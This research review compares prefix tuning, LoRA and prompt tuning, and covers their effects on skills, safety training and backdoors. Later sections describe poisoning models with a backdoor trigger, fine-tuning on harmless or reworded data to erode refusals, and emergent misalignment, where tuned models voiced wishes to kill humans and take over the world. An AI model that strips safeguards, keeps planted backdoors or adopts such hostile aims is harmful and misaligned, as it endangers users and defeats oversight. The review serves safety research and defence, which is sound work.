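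A prefix worked well when the model already had the skill. In one experiment, a model with four attention heads learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix also learned to combine two old skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. The prefix reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it appears.

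A rank-1 LoRA adapter with as many parameters as a 12-position prefix reached 92% on the counting task, while the prefix reached 0%. The adapter covered only the feed-forward layers, so it left the attention matrices unchanged, as the prefix did. Frozen attention matrices therefore can't fully explain why the prefix failed. LoRA applies trained weights to the input itself, whereas in a prefix the input affects only how much attention the trained vectors get.

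Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) derive a similar limit from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities learned from its training data and updates them based on the prompt. Suppose a network has learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A prompt of 80 heads and 20 tails makes it predict about 80% heads. But no series of flips can make it predict as if the coin came from a bag in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%, because the flips always make one bias the most likely and the bag requires two. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by tuning the weights. The argument applies most directly to prompts made of ordinary tokens, because soft prompts can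 contain vectors that no token produces.

In the first version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues drew a hopeful conclusion for safety, that prefixes and prompts won't destroy pretrained skills and can't steer a model towards new harmful behaviour. The first claim is true of the stored weights, but accuracy on each of the other three tasks fell from about 25% to 0% while the prefix that selected ascending order was in place. The second claim gives little protection if the model can already behave harmfully. The researchers recognise this, and say the success of adversarial prompts shows that current safety training hides undesirable skills without removing them.

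### How many layers change the picture?

Relative attention is fixed only for a given set of inputs to the layer. A prefix in the first layer changes what the second layer receives, so two layers are enough for it to change relative attention. Suppose the prefix has a weight of 0.2 for every token, and the first attention layer feeds directly into the second. Each token's vector x becomes 0.8x + 0.2p. The second layer's scores depend on pairs of tokens. Leaving out terms that are the same for every token being compared, the new score that token i gives to token j is

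0.64 × (old score) + 0.16 × bⱼ

where bⱼ measures how strongly token j matches the prefix's vector. If two tokens had scores of 2 and 1, their first terms are now 1.28 and 0.64. If b is 0 for the first token and 10 for the second, the totals are 1.28 and 2.24, and the order has reversed.

The prefix is still less flexible than full fine-tuning here, because every token that attends to token j adds the same bonus to it, whereas full fine-tuning can change how any particular pair of tokens interact. The effects become much harder to describe with feed-forward layers and dozens more attention layers.

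*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefixes substantially alter attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes alter them more. The prefixes still performed worse than LoRA with a similar number of parameters, and the paper suggests this is because the prefix and the input compete for attention. Suppose the prefix adds 25 to the denominator of the attention weights and each input token adds 1. The prefix's weight is then 0.71 with 10 input tokens, 0.2 with 100 and 0.024 with 1,000. The prefix can therefore leave little attention for the user's request when the input is short, and may have almost no effect when it is long.

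Wang and colleagues therefore moved the trained part outside the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights), so that it adds to the original output without shrinking it. Across six tests with few training examples, this version averaged 8.1 points higher than LoRA and 29.4 points higher than ordinary prefix tuning, so ordinary prefixes were about 21 points behind LoRA. However, training can give prefix positions higher scores, so long inputs don't always dilute them. Gupta and colleagues' prefixes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on hard science questions.

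### Can a prefix produce any behaviour?

In theory, a prefix can make a suitable frozen model approximate any continuous function. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) construct an attention head that does this for functions of a single fixed-length vector. Each prefix position stores a point and the desired output at that point. The head averages the stored outputs, giving the most weight to the points nearest the input. The prefix acts as a lookup table, so the head doesn't need a new attention pattern. For sequences of T tokens, the construction uses T + 2 attention layers.

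These theorems don't show that a prefix can do the same in a real language model. Petrov and colleagues chose the frozen weights to make the construction work, and they say that ordinary pretraining is very unlikely to produce the weights needed for sequences. The prefixes could also be impossibly long. If ε is the allowed error and m is the dimension of the sphere on which the inputs lie, the length that the proof guarantees to be enough grows in proportion to

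ε^(−10 − 14m − 4m²)

In the smallest case covered, m = 8, the exponent is −378, so halving the allowed error multiplies the prefix length guaranteed to be enough by 2³⁷⁸, or roughly 10¹¹⁴. A much shorter prefix might also work, since the researchers don't know how tight their bound is.

Later work weakens the objection about specially chosen weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions given the right soft prompt. The proof calculates the prompt directly from the desired function, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. The length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the model also trade off against one another.

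*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that prompt tuning a transformer with one layer and one attention head can be enough to approximate a wide class of functions of whole sequences. It also proves that the number of soft-prompt tokens needed to memorise an arbitrary dataset can grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. The theorems therefore don't guarantee in general that a prefix will keep a model close to its pretrained behaviour, although a short prefix on a real model is far more limited than they might suggest.

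### Large prefixes and large LoRA adapters

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) compared prefix tuning with LoRA as ways to store a long document. Normally, a user who has questions about a document puts all of it in the model's context, which takes a lot of memory because the model stores keys and values for every token. A cartridge is a much smaller set of trained keys and values that replaces the document, so it is a form of prefix.

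To train a cartridge, the researchers first have the model hold short conversations about pieces of the document. They then adjust the cartridge so that the model predicts the same next tokens without the document as the original model does with the relevant piece in its context. They trained both prefixes and LoRA adapters of the same size in memory this way. To measure side effects, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge unrelated to the documents.

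| Size of the trained part | Prefix, MMLU score | LoRA, MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (0.15 GB) | 54.7% | 60.0% or 54.7% |
| Largest (about 1 GB) | 54.3% | 45.3% |

Eyuboglu and colleagues give two figures for LoRA's score before the decline, 60.0% in the appendix and 54.7% in the main text. If the appendix is right and the figure belongs to the smallest adapter, small LoRA adapters preserved more general knowledge than prefixes did, and the order reversed as the adapters grew. If the main text is right, the two methods started with the same score. Either way, LoRA's score fell sharply as adapter size increased, while the prefix's barely changed. They describe these as changes between adapter sizes, so the figures don't show how much either method lost relative to the untuned model.

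LoRA forgot more at large sizes, even though it had not learned more. On LongHealth, a set of questions about medical records, the largest prefix scored 55.6% and a LoRA adapter of the same size scored 41.3%. LoRA's best score at any size was 47.25%, with a 0.26-gigabyte adapter.

The largest LoRA adapter was also much larger than usual, with a rank of 1,632. At 16 bits per parameter, its 1.06 gigabytes hold about 530 million parameters, about 13 times as many as a rank-16 adapter on every matrix of a seven-billion-parameter model. The results therefore don't show that an ordinary LoRA adapter damages general knowledge more than a prefix does.

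Eyuboglu and colleagues say they don't know why prefixes held up so much better. One possible reason is that the model may pay little attention to the prefix when a question is unrelated to the document, and so behave almost as if the prefix weren't there. LoRA has no such mechanism for reducing the effect of its update. However, Petrov and colleagues found that attention to their prefixes was nearly constant whatever the input, so testing this explanation would require measuring attention to the larger prefixes.

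The prefixes' performance depended heavily on their starting values and on whether training could change their first position. Prefixes that started as random vectors scored only 29.9% on LongHealth, compared with 51.3% when they started as the model's keys and values for unrelated text and 55.3% when they started from the opening of the document itself. The first position represents the marker that begins every sequence, which normally receives a lot of attention. When training could change this position, the MMLU score dropped below 30% at times in some runs, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a single badly trained position can disrupt the whole model even though all its weights are frozen.

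### Safety and fairness under four small methods

Taraghi and colleagues studied the side effects of tuning on safety and social bias. They trained four instruction-tuned models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning or P-tuning, a variant of prompt tuning that also trains continuous vectors in the prompt. They varied the dataset, learning rate, length of training and training objective, and repeated each setting three times. Of the 264 resulting models, they removed 10 that failed to run properly and 19 whose conversation had become extremely poor, leaving 235. They later trained 96 more on programming tasks.

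The safety test consisted of 330 harmful requests, and an automated judge decided whether each response was safe. The fairness test consisted of 15,876 multiple-choice questions about social groups, some of which can't be answered from the text provided. For example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class, and the model is asked which of them is bad at mathematics, where the correct answer is that we can't tell.

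Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points across all the conversational models, which was not statistically significant, but the methods differed more clearly. P-tuning lowered the average safety score in all eleven categories of harmful request, and prompt tuning lowered it in seven. LoRA and IA3 each raised it in six. IA3 was the most consistent. Its changes in safety had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 10.9 for P-tuning. In direct comparisons, IA3 did better than both prompt-based methods. LoRA did better than P-tuning, but no significant difference is reported between LoRA and prompt tuning.

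The starting model mattered about as much as the method did.

| Starting model | Safe responses before tuning | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.9% | Changed little under any method |
| Gemma-7B | 92.1% | Fell in all eleven categories |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | Rose slightly on average |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | Often rose with LoRA and IA3, fell sharply with P-tuning |

Mistral's developers released this model without specific safety training, so LoRA made it safer by moving it away from its starting behaviour rather than by preserving earlier safeguards. A good safety score after tuning therefore doesn't show that the method changed the model less.

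Fairness followed a similar pattern. The prompt-based methods lowered accuracy both on questions with enough information and on questions without it. IA3 caused no significant decline on any of the fairness measures, and LoRA did second best. No method consistently reduced bias. Llama's safety barely changed, but in the worst-affected quarter of its tuned versions, accuracy on questions without enough information fell by at least 30 percentage points.

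The ranking of methods was similar after training on programming tasks. It also held when the researchers varied LoRA's rank, the number of soft-prompt vectors and the parts of the model that IA3 scaled. The broad order was the same with a second automated judge.

Taraghi and colleagues suggest that LoRA and IA3 leave safeguards more intact, while prompt-based methods may bypass them by changing the input more directly. Their experiments don't test this explanation. A simpler one may be that LoRA and IA3 are designed to leave the model unchanged until training begins, while a soft prompt immediately adds new vectors to the context, which can disturb the model before any training. Taraghi and colleagues used their software's default settings for each method and recommend testing other ways of initialising the prompts.

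The study also had no fully fine-tuned models, so it can't show whether any of the four methods preserves safety better than full fine-tuning. It left out prefix tuning because the software didn't support it for some of the models.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Trained context vectors caused less damage than LoRA in one study and more in the other. The experiments had little in common, so these results may not conflict.

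| | Eyuboglu and colleagues | Taraghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors | Keys and values at every layer | Vectors in the prompt |
| Starting values | Taken from real text | Software defaults |
| LoRA rank | Up to 1,632 | 4 in the main experiments |
| Training target | The starting model's own predictions with the document | Conversations and code written mostly by other models |
| Side effects measured | General knowledge | Safety and social bias |

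The training data probably affected how much damage each study found overall. Training a model to imitate the starting model's own predictions should keep it closer to its earlier behaviour than training it to imitate other models. But each study used the same kind of data for all its methods, so the data alone can't easily explain why the methods ranked differently across studies.

The size of the LoRA adapters is a more likely reason. Eyuboglu and colleagues found the large gap at ranks hundreds of times higher than Taraghi and colleagues used, and at small sizes their LoRA adapters did at least as well as the prefixes. The prefixes' starting values may also matter. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started their prefixes from random vectors, those performed badly too, although they report this for questions about the document, not general knowledge.

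The two studies also measured different kinds of harm, so we can't infer from the stable MMLU scores that large prefixes would preserve safety, or from the poor safety results that soft prompts erased knowledge.

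## Does parameter-efficient tuning preserve safety training, and does it preserve a model's faults too?

LoRA often preserves more of a model's safety training than full fine-tuning does when the new data is harmless, but it gives little protection when even a small share of the data is harmful. LoRA can also preserve faults. In experiments with backdoored models, ordinary LoRA nearly always left the backdoor working, while full fine-tuning sometimes removed it.

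### How models learn to refuse, and why harmless training can undo it

A pretrained model learns about weapons, fraud and malware from its training data. Developers later train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This teaches the model to refuse such requests, but it removes little of the underlying knowledge.

Much of the difference between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version appears in a few words. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests. The tokens whose probability rose most with tuning included "I", "'m", "cannot" and "assistant". They then added 5 to the pretrained model's logits for the top 50 such tokens at every step, which multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted one by about 148. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer (the attack success rate) fell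 from 33.5% to 0.5%. Boosting 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Such a crude change might also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the result shows how refusals begin but doesn't explain how a model decides when to refuse.

Harmless training data can weaken refusals because its examples nearly always answer the request. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and tuning raises the log-odds of answering by 3 for every kind of request. The model then refuses the harmful request only about 31% of the time. For a harmless request that it already answered 99% of the time, the rate rises only to 99.95%, so an engineer who tests only harmless requests would not notice the change.

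Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found signs of this in a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training. They tuned it on 100 harmless examples and decoded its intermediate activations into token scores. On harmful requests, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant openings rose earlier and higher. Starting the reply with words such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, which suggests the model could still recognise harmful requests.

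They also argue that the final layer causes the change, because copying that layer's activation from the safe model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores follow the final layer. Copying its activation would therefore transfer almost any difference in the next token, even one that arose in an earlier layer.

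Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid much of its safety training. Ordinary instruction data also weakened safety, though less. When they tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods on a safety-trained Llama 2 model, safety declined under every method, by differing amounts.

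### Why a small update might be expected to miss the safety directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that real training does move the weights in the directions that safety depends on, even if there are only a few such directions among billions. The paper also formally states the argument it disputes, that most updates should miss so few directions.

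They measure damage to safety as the KL divergence between the starting and tuned models on safety-related prompts, with the starting model first. This assumes that the starting model already behaves ideally on those prompts. For a small update Δθ, the divergence is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's outputs on those prompts are to a change in each direction. The theorem considers an update of length η in a random direction among n weights. Apart from terms that vanish faster as η shrinks, the expected damage is

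η² × Tr(F) / 2n

Tr(F) is the total sensitivity over all directions, so the damage depends on the average sensitivity, which is tiny if only a few directions matter. On average, a random update also puts a share d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d independent directions. With n = eight billion weights and d = 1,000 safety directions, that share is one part in eight million.

The theorem does not imply that training fewer parameters is safer. A random update within a randomly chosen small subspace is still a random direction in the full space, so its expected damage is the same as for any other random update of that length. The theorem implies that shorter updates are safer, but an adapter with few parameters can still produce a long one.

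Real training also breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. Gradient descent updates aren't random, because their directions depend on how they affect the outputs, and the sensitive directions change as the weights move. Springer and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which training on harmless data quickly damaged safety. They also cite a finding that disabling a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while disabling a random 3% had a negligible effect. The training results contradict the theorem, but the second finding fits it quite well, since the random change did little harm.

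### How training could drift into the safety directions

Springer and colleagues propose that the curvature of the training loss bends the path of training towards the safety directions, even when the first step avoids them. If g is the gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the position after a short training time t is

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

The first term can be perpendicular to every safety direction even when the second is not. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero, and only y affects safety. If the training loss is x + xy, the gradient at the start points entirely along x, so the first step doesn't change y. But once x is negative, increasing y lowers the loss, and y grows as roughly t²/2, where t is training time. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training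 time multiplies the damage by 16.

The general result requires three conditions, which the paper calls the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must depend mainly on a few sensitive directions, the first step must nearly avoid them, and the curvature must push the path into them with at least some strength γ. Damage to safety then grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. If the first step slightly overlaps the safety directions, the lower bound on the drift is uninformative until t is large enough for the curvature term to outweigh the overlap.

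The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if the conditions hold. They confirmed that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not measure the curvature term, which they say would take too much computation. Guo and colleagues provide some indirect support. They applied full fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and the attack success rate still exceeded 50%. This fits the idea that avoiding safety directions at the start isn't enough, but it doesn't show that curvature is the cause.

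### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same harmless data

Guo and colleagues also compared the two methods on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Both starting models were instruction-tuned. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

| Model and method | Before tuning | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
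| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

LoRA did better in every case, including with models given extra safety training, but its protection for Llama had weakened considerably by 5,000 examples. The extra safety training didn't reliably make Llama more robust. Training on 256 additional safety examples cut its attack success rate to zero, but LoRA tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 24.5%, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. A version trained on about 10,000 additional safety examples also did worse than the ordinary model after LoRA tuning on 100 harmless examples (11.0%), but it did better after 5,000 (31.2%, compared with 44.8%).

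The comparison probably exaggerates LoRA's advantage. LoRA may have learned less from the data, because its larger batches gave it fewer training steps and its learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines found that LoRA usually learns best at about ten times. The full fine-tuning settings also badly damaged Llama's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, little better than guessing. With LoRA it never fell below 65%. But general damage doesn't fully explain the loss of safety, since Qwen lost less than five MMLU points after 100 examples of full fine-tuning and still became much less safe.

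Guo and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps by preventing the last layers from becoming too sensitive to small weight changes, but one of their experiments gives this explanation little support. They measured this sensitivity, called sharpness, as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. In one of the final layer's feed-forward matrices, full fine-tuning on 100 examples multiplied the sharpness for refusals by 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. If limiting sharpness were the main reason LoRA helps, a method that targets sharpness directly should also protect the model well. They tried ASAM, which trains all the weights but looks for flatter regions of the loss. Attacks on Llama still succeeded 63.3% of the time after 100 examples, although ASAM's settings may have been poor.

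Springer and colleagues' second comparison used instruction-tuned models and had more mixed results. A judge model rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
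| General instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

LoRA preserved safety better than full fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons on harmless data, although the differences were small for Qwen. On openly harmful data, LoRA left both models more harmful. Neither method was consistently safer on the bad-advice datasets that researchers use to study emergent misalignment. The starting model often mattered more than the method. For example, LoRA training on mathematics problems raised Qwen's score to 3.63 but left Llama's unchanged.

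These experiments hold the training data fixed, but neither compares the two methods at equal performance on the trained task. Guo and colleagues did not match task performance, and Springer and colleagues compared only harm scores, so we can't tell how much of LoRA's advantage comes from learning less of the task. The same doubt applies to the finding that LoRA forgets less.

### The same adapter with different data

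Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that LoRA tuning on ordinary data did almost no harm to a model's safety. They trained rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 250 steps, using 100 general instructions. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.01 before tuning and 1.00 afterwards. Guo and colleagues report the percentage of unsafe answers to a different set of requests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But both studies suggest that LoRA training on a small amount of ordinary data can leave this model's refusals largely intact.

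That safety depends on the data. When the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 ordinary examples, its harm score was 1.13. When they reworded the requests so that training worked more strongly against the model's tendency to refuse, but kept the original harmless answers, the score was 2.82. A content filter flagged none of these examples as harmful. The adapters were small in both cases, so their size can't explain the difference. The tuned model still refused about 3% of ordinary requests, the same as before, so tests on ordinary requests would have missed the change.

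A good safety score can also mislead. In a further test, the researchers trained the same kind of adapter to give one fixed refusal. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the model also refused every harmless request in the test set. Safety evaluations should therefore also measure how often the model still answers legitimate requests.

Automated judges can also distort safety measurements. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter replied to harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The researchers conclude that these labels reflected a loss of ability rather than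 a loss of safety.

They recommend choosing training settings by performance on a task with checkable answers before measuring safety. Alpaca, the dataset most often used in this research, has no standard measure of task performance. In their LoRA runs on checkable tasks, harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before tuning, and task accuracy was usually at its highest. A study's conclusion about whether LoRA damages safety could therefore depend on which pass it measured.

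### When LoRA preserves a backdoor

Staying close to the starting model helps only to the extent that the starting model is good. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted a backdoor in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models by poisoning them, so that a trigger in the text made each model choose the attacker's label more than 95% of the time. The trigger was either the rare string "mn" or a fixed sentence about watching a film. They then trained the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting user might, and tested the trigger again.

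The table gives attack success rates for the "mn" trigger, averaged over the three models from the published results. The rate is the share of triggered texts that receive the attacker's label. RoRA is the researchers' modified version of LoRA.

| Clean training task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 41.7% | 99.8% | 5.4% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 62.9% | 97.5% | 4.8% |
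| Grammar judgements (CoLA) | 99.8% | 100.0% | 13.6% |

LoRA never brought the rate below 84% in any of the 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. Full fine-tuning brought it below 50% in eight of them, so it was better at removing backdoors but far from reliable.

The grammar results are hard to interpret. The attacker's target was label 0, which in CoLA means "ungrammatical", and inserting a stray "mn" into a sentence may make it ungrammatical. A model that had lost its backdoor could still choose label 0, which would count as a successful attack. The review results don't have this problem, because the trigger doesn't change whether a review is positive.

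Earlier researchers had mostly blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the update is too weak and points in the wrong directions. Because LoRA leaves the poisoned weights in place, its update must outweigh the push that the trigger produces. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that the correct label wins whenever the scale applied to the update exceeds

s* = [b / (c − t)] × (σ₀ / σ₁)

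σ₀ and σ₁ are the largest singular values of the frozen matrix and the update, which measure the most that each can stretch an input. The other terms lie between 0 and 1. b measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label, c how strongly the update pushes towards the correct one, and t how much the trigger can disturb the update's push. The guarantee applies only if c is greater than t.

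Suppose σ₀ is 10, σ₁ is 0.5, b is 0.5, c is 0.6 and t is 0.1. The threshold is then 1 × 20 = 20. An engineer would have to make the update more than 20 times stronger to be sure of defeating the trigger.

LoRA updates measured in BERT and RoBERTa were much weaker than the frozen weights, partly because the poisoned models could already do much of the new task. A BERT model poisoned using film reviews classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any further training. The clean data also contains no triggers, so nothing in it directly trains the model to ignore them.

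When the researchers scaled up a finished LoRA update, the backdoor kept working until the scale passed a threshold and then failed abruptly, much as the theory predicts. Very large scales also reduced accuracy on clean text. RoRA therefore makes three changes:

- During training, it randomly drops 10% of the frozen weights' contribution, so that the update has to do more of the work.
- It penalises updates that overlap with the frozen matrix's own directions, since some of these may respond to the trigger.
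- After training, it rescales each update until its largest singular value equals that of the frozen matrix.

The random dropping accounted for much of the reduction in attack success. With the "mn" trigger and film reviews, it alone reduced LLaMA's attack success rate from 100% to 23.0%, while the overlap penalty alone reduced it only to 77.5%. All three together reduced it to 2.3%.

RoRA keeps the low rank and removes backdoors better than full fine-tuning, so low rank can't be the main obstacle to removing them. But it works by making the update as strong as the original weights, which gives up some of the closeness to the pretrained model that made LoRA attractive. Luong and Chen measured accuracy on the trained task and the success of the attack, but didn't measure whether RoRA damaged other abilities. They tested only text classifiers, so we don't know whether RoRA would remove a backdoor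 from a conversational model.

LoRA doesn't necessarily preserve good and bad behaviour equally, so a user could lose a model's safety training and keep a backdoor. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, tuning on 5,000 harmless examples removed much of Llama's tendency to refuse. Tuning on clean reviews left the backdoors almost untouched. This is probably because learning to answer every ordinary request works against refusing in general, while learning to classify reviews provides little signal to change the response to "mn".

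### Protecting refusals directly

Limiting the number of trained parameters restricts all learning, whether or not it affects safety. Some newer defences instead penalise changes to refusal. Wang, Shi and colleagues designed one called PACT, which adds a KL penalty to the ordinary training loss to try to keep the probabilities of 50 refusal-related tokens close to the starting model's. The other tokens stay largely free to change.

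Every run in their study used rank-8 LoRA, so the parameter limit was the same with and without the defence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic. With purely harmless data, plain LoRA raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, only from 7.0% to 8.0%. When 10% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, the rate rose to 95.0%. Llama Guard, which judged the answers, can misjudge very short replies, but the low rate after harmless training suggests that such errors don't explain the increase.

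The researchers then added the parts of PACT one at a time, using the training set with 10% harmful examples.

| Training method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 95.0% |
| With a KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% |
| With the penalty only on refusal-related tokens | 69.0% |
| With more weight on the most important of these | 51.5% |
| With a corrected reference | 10.5% |
| With the correction fading later in the answer (full PACT) | 13.5% |

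Limiting the penalty to the tokens that need protection helped only slightly, though the paper emphasises how few of them there are. The largest improvement came from correcting the starting model's predictions, which the tuned model has to match. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the starting model predicts each word after reading the request and the harmful words so far. This makes it less inclined to refuse, so matching its predictions does little to preserve refusals. PACT mixes in the predictions the starting model makes when it sees the answer so far but not the request.

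The full PACT method was nearly as accurate as plain LoRA on the news task (89.1% compared with 89.9%). It was also more consistent than Safe LoRA, a defence that projects risky weight updates onto directions associated with safety training. Safe LoRA kept Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate at 9.0% after training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, but left Qwen's at 95.0% on the news task. PACT's designers ran these tests, but the results fit the evidence that changes in outputs predict forgetting better than changes in weights do.

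RefusalGuard, from Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protects refusals inside the network. The weights stay frozen, and training learns small, low-rank edits to the activations. Before training, the researchers find the directions in the starting model's activations that are associated with refusal. The training objective then becomes

task loss + λ × ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an activation before the edit and h′ is the activation after it. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an edit moves an activation by 3 along a refusal direction and by 4 at right angles to it, the penalty counts only the 3. The model can still learn through the other directions.

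Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples with plain LoRA led to an attack success rate of 70.5% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, the rate was 0.85%. Low-rank activation edits without RefusalGuard's penalty also weakened refusals rapidly, so the edits alone don't explain the protection.

On a separate measure of harm, 21% of RefusalGuard's responses received the highest or nearly the highest rating, compared with 67% for LoRA. Yet the paper also reports that the RefusalGuard model refused 99% of the requests. Some responses may contain both a refusal and harmful content, or one of the measures may be unreliable. RefusalGuard still did much better than LoRA, but the 0.85% figure probably makes the model look safer than it was.

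RefusalGuard also preserved less general ability than plain LoRA. After tuning on the same ten examples, the model scored 67.0% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 76.0% for LoRA, and it was 6.5 points behind on two other tests. The penalty restricts only edits along the refusal directions, so a model can keep refusing while its other behaviour changes.

Both defences use the starting model as their reference. PACT matches its probabilities for refusal-related tokens, and RefusalGuard protects the refusal directions found in its activations. If the starting model has a backdoor, or already complies with requests it should refuse, neither penalty trains the model to correct the fault.

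## Can a tighter limit on parameters make unwanted behaviour spread further?

A tighter limit on parameters may sometimes make unwanted behaviour spread further, but the evidence comes mostly from one training dataset and one family of models. When researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code, it gave ten times as many harmful answers to unrelated questions after LoRA as after full fine-tuning. When they trained it on openly harmful medical advice, the two methods gave similar results.

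### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw, such as letting too many people change a file. The tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that GPT-4o said it was willing to kill humans and wanted to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

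Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Giordani notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on insecure code with an educational purpose didn't either. Because that code was also insecure, this result suggests the model responds to what the flaws imply about the assistant's intentions.

To measure the effect, researchers usually ask open-ended questions and have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates for the same answers also change substantially with a different judge or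 threshold, so small differences between studies mean little.

Betley and colleagues didn't test whether the training method mattered. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, they say they used LoRA for all their open models and suggest trying full fine-tuning. They don't know how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works but are certain that it is parameter-efficient. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, say the same service changes all the weights. Neither team gives evidence for its claim about the service, so we can't tell from the GPT-4o results which method causes more misalignment.

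### Why a constraint might cause the spread

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that LoRA's constraint causes the broad misalignment. A model could learn to write insecure code by building a narrow skill for putting flaws into programs, or by strengthening a general trait it already has, such as ill will towards the user. The second route, which Cundy compares to method acting, would also make many other kinds of harm more likely. A narrow skill needs new features, which a small adapter may not have room for, while strengthening an existing trait could take very few parameters.

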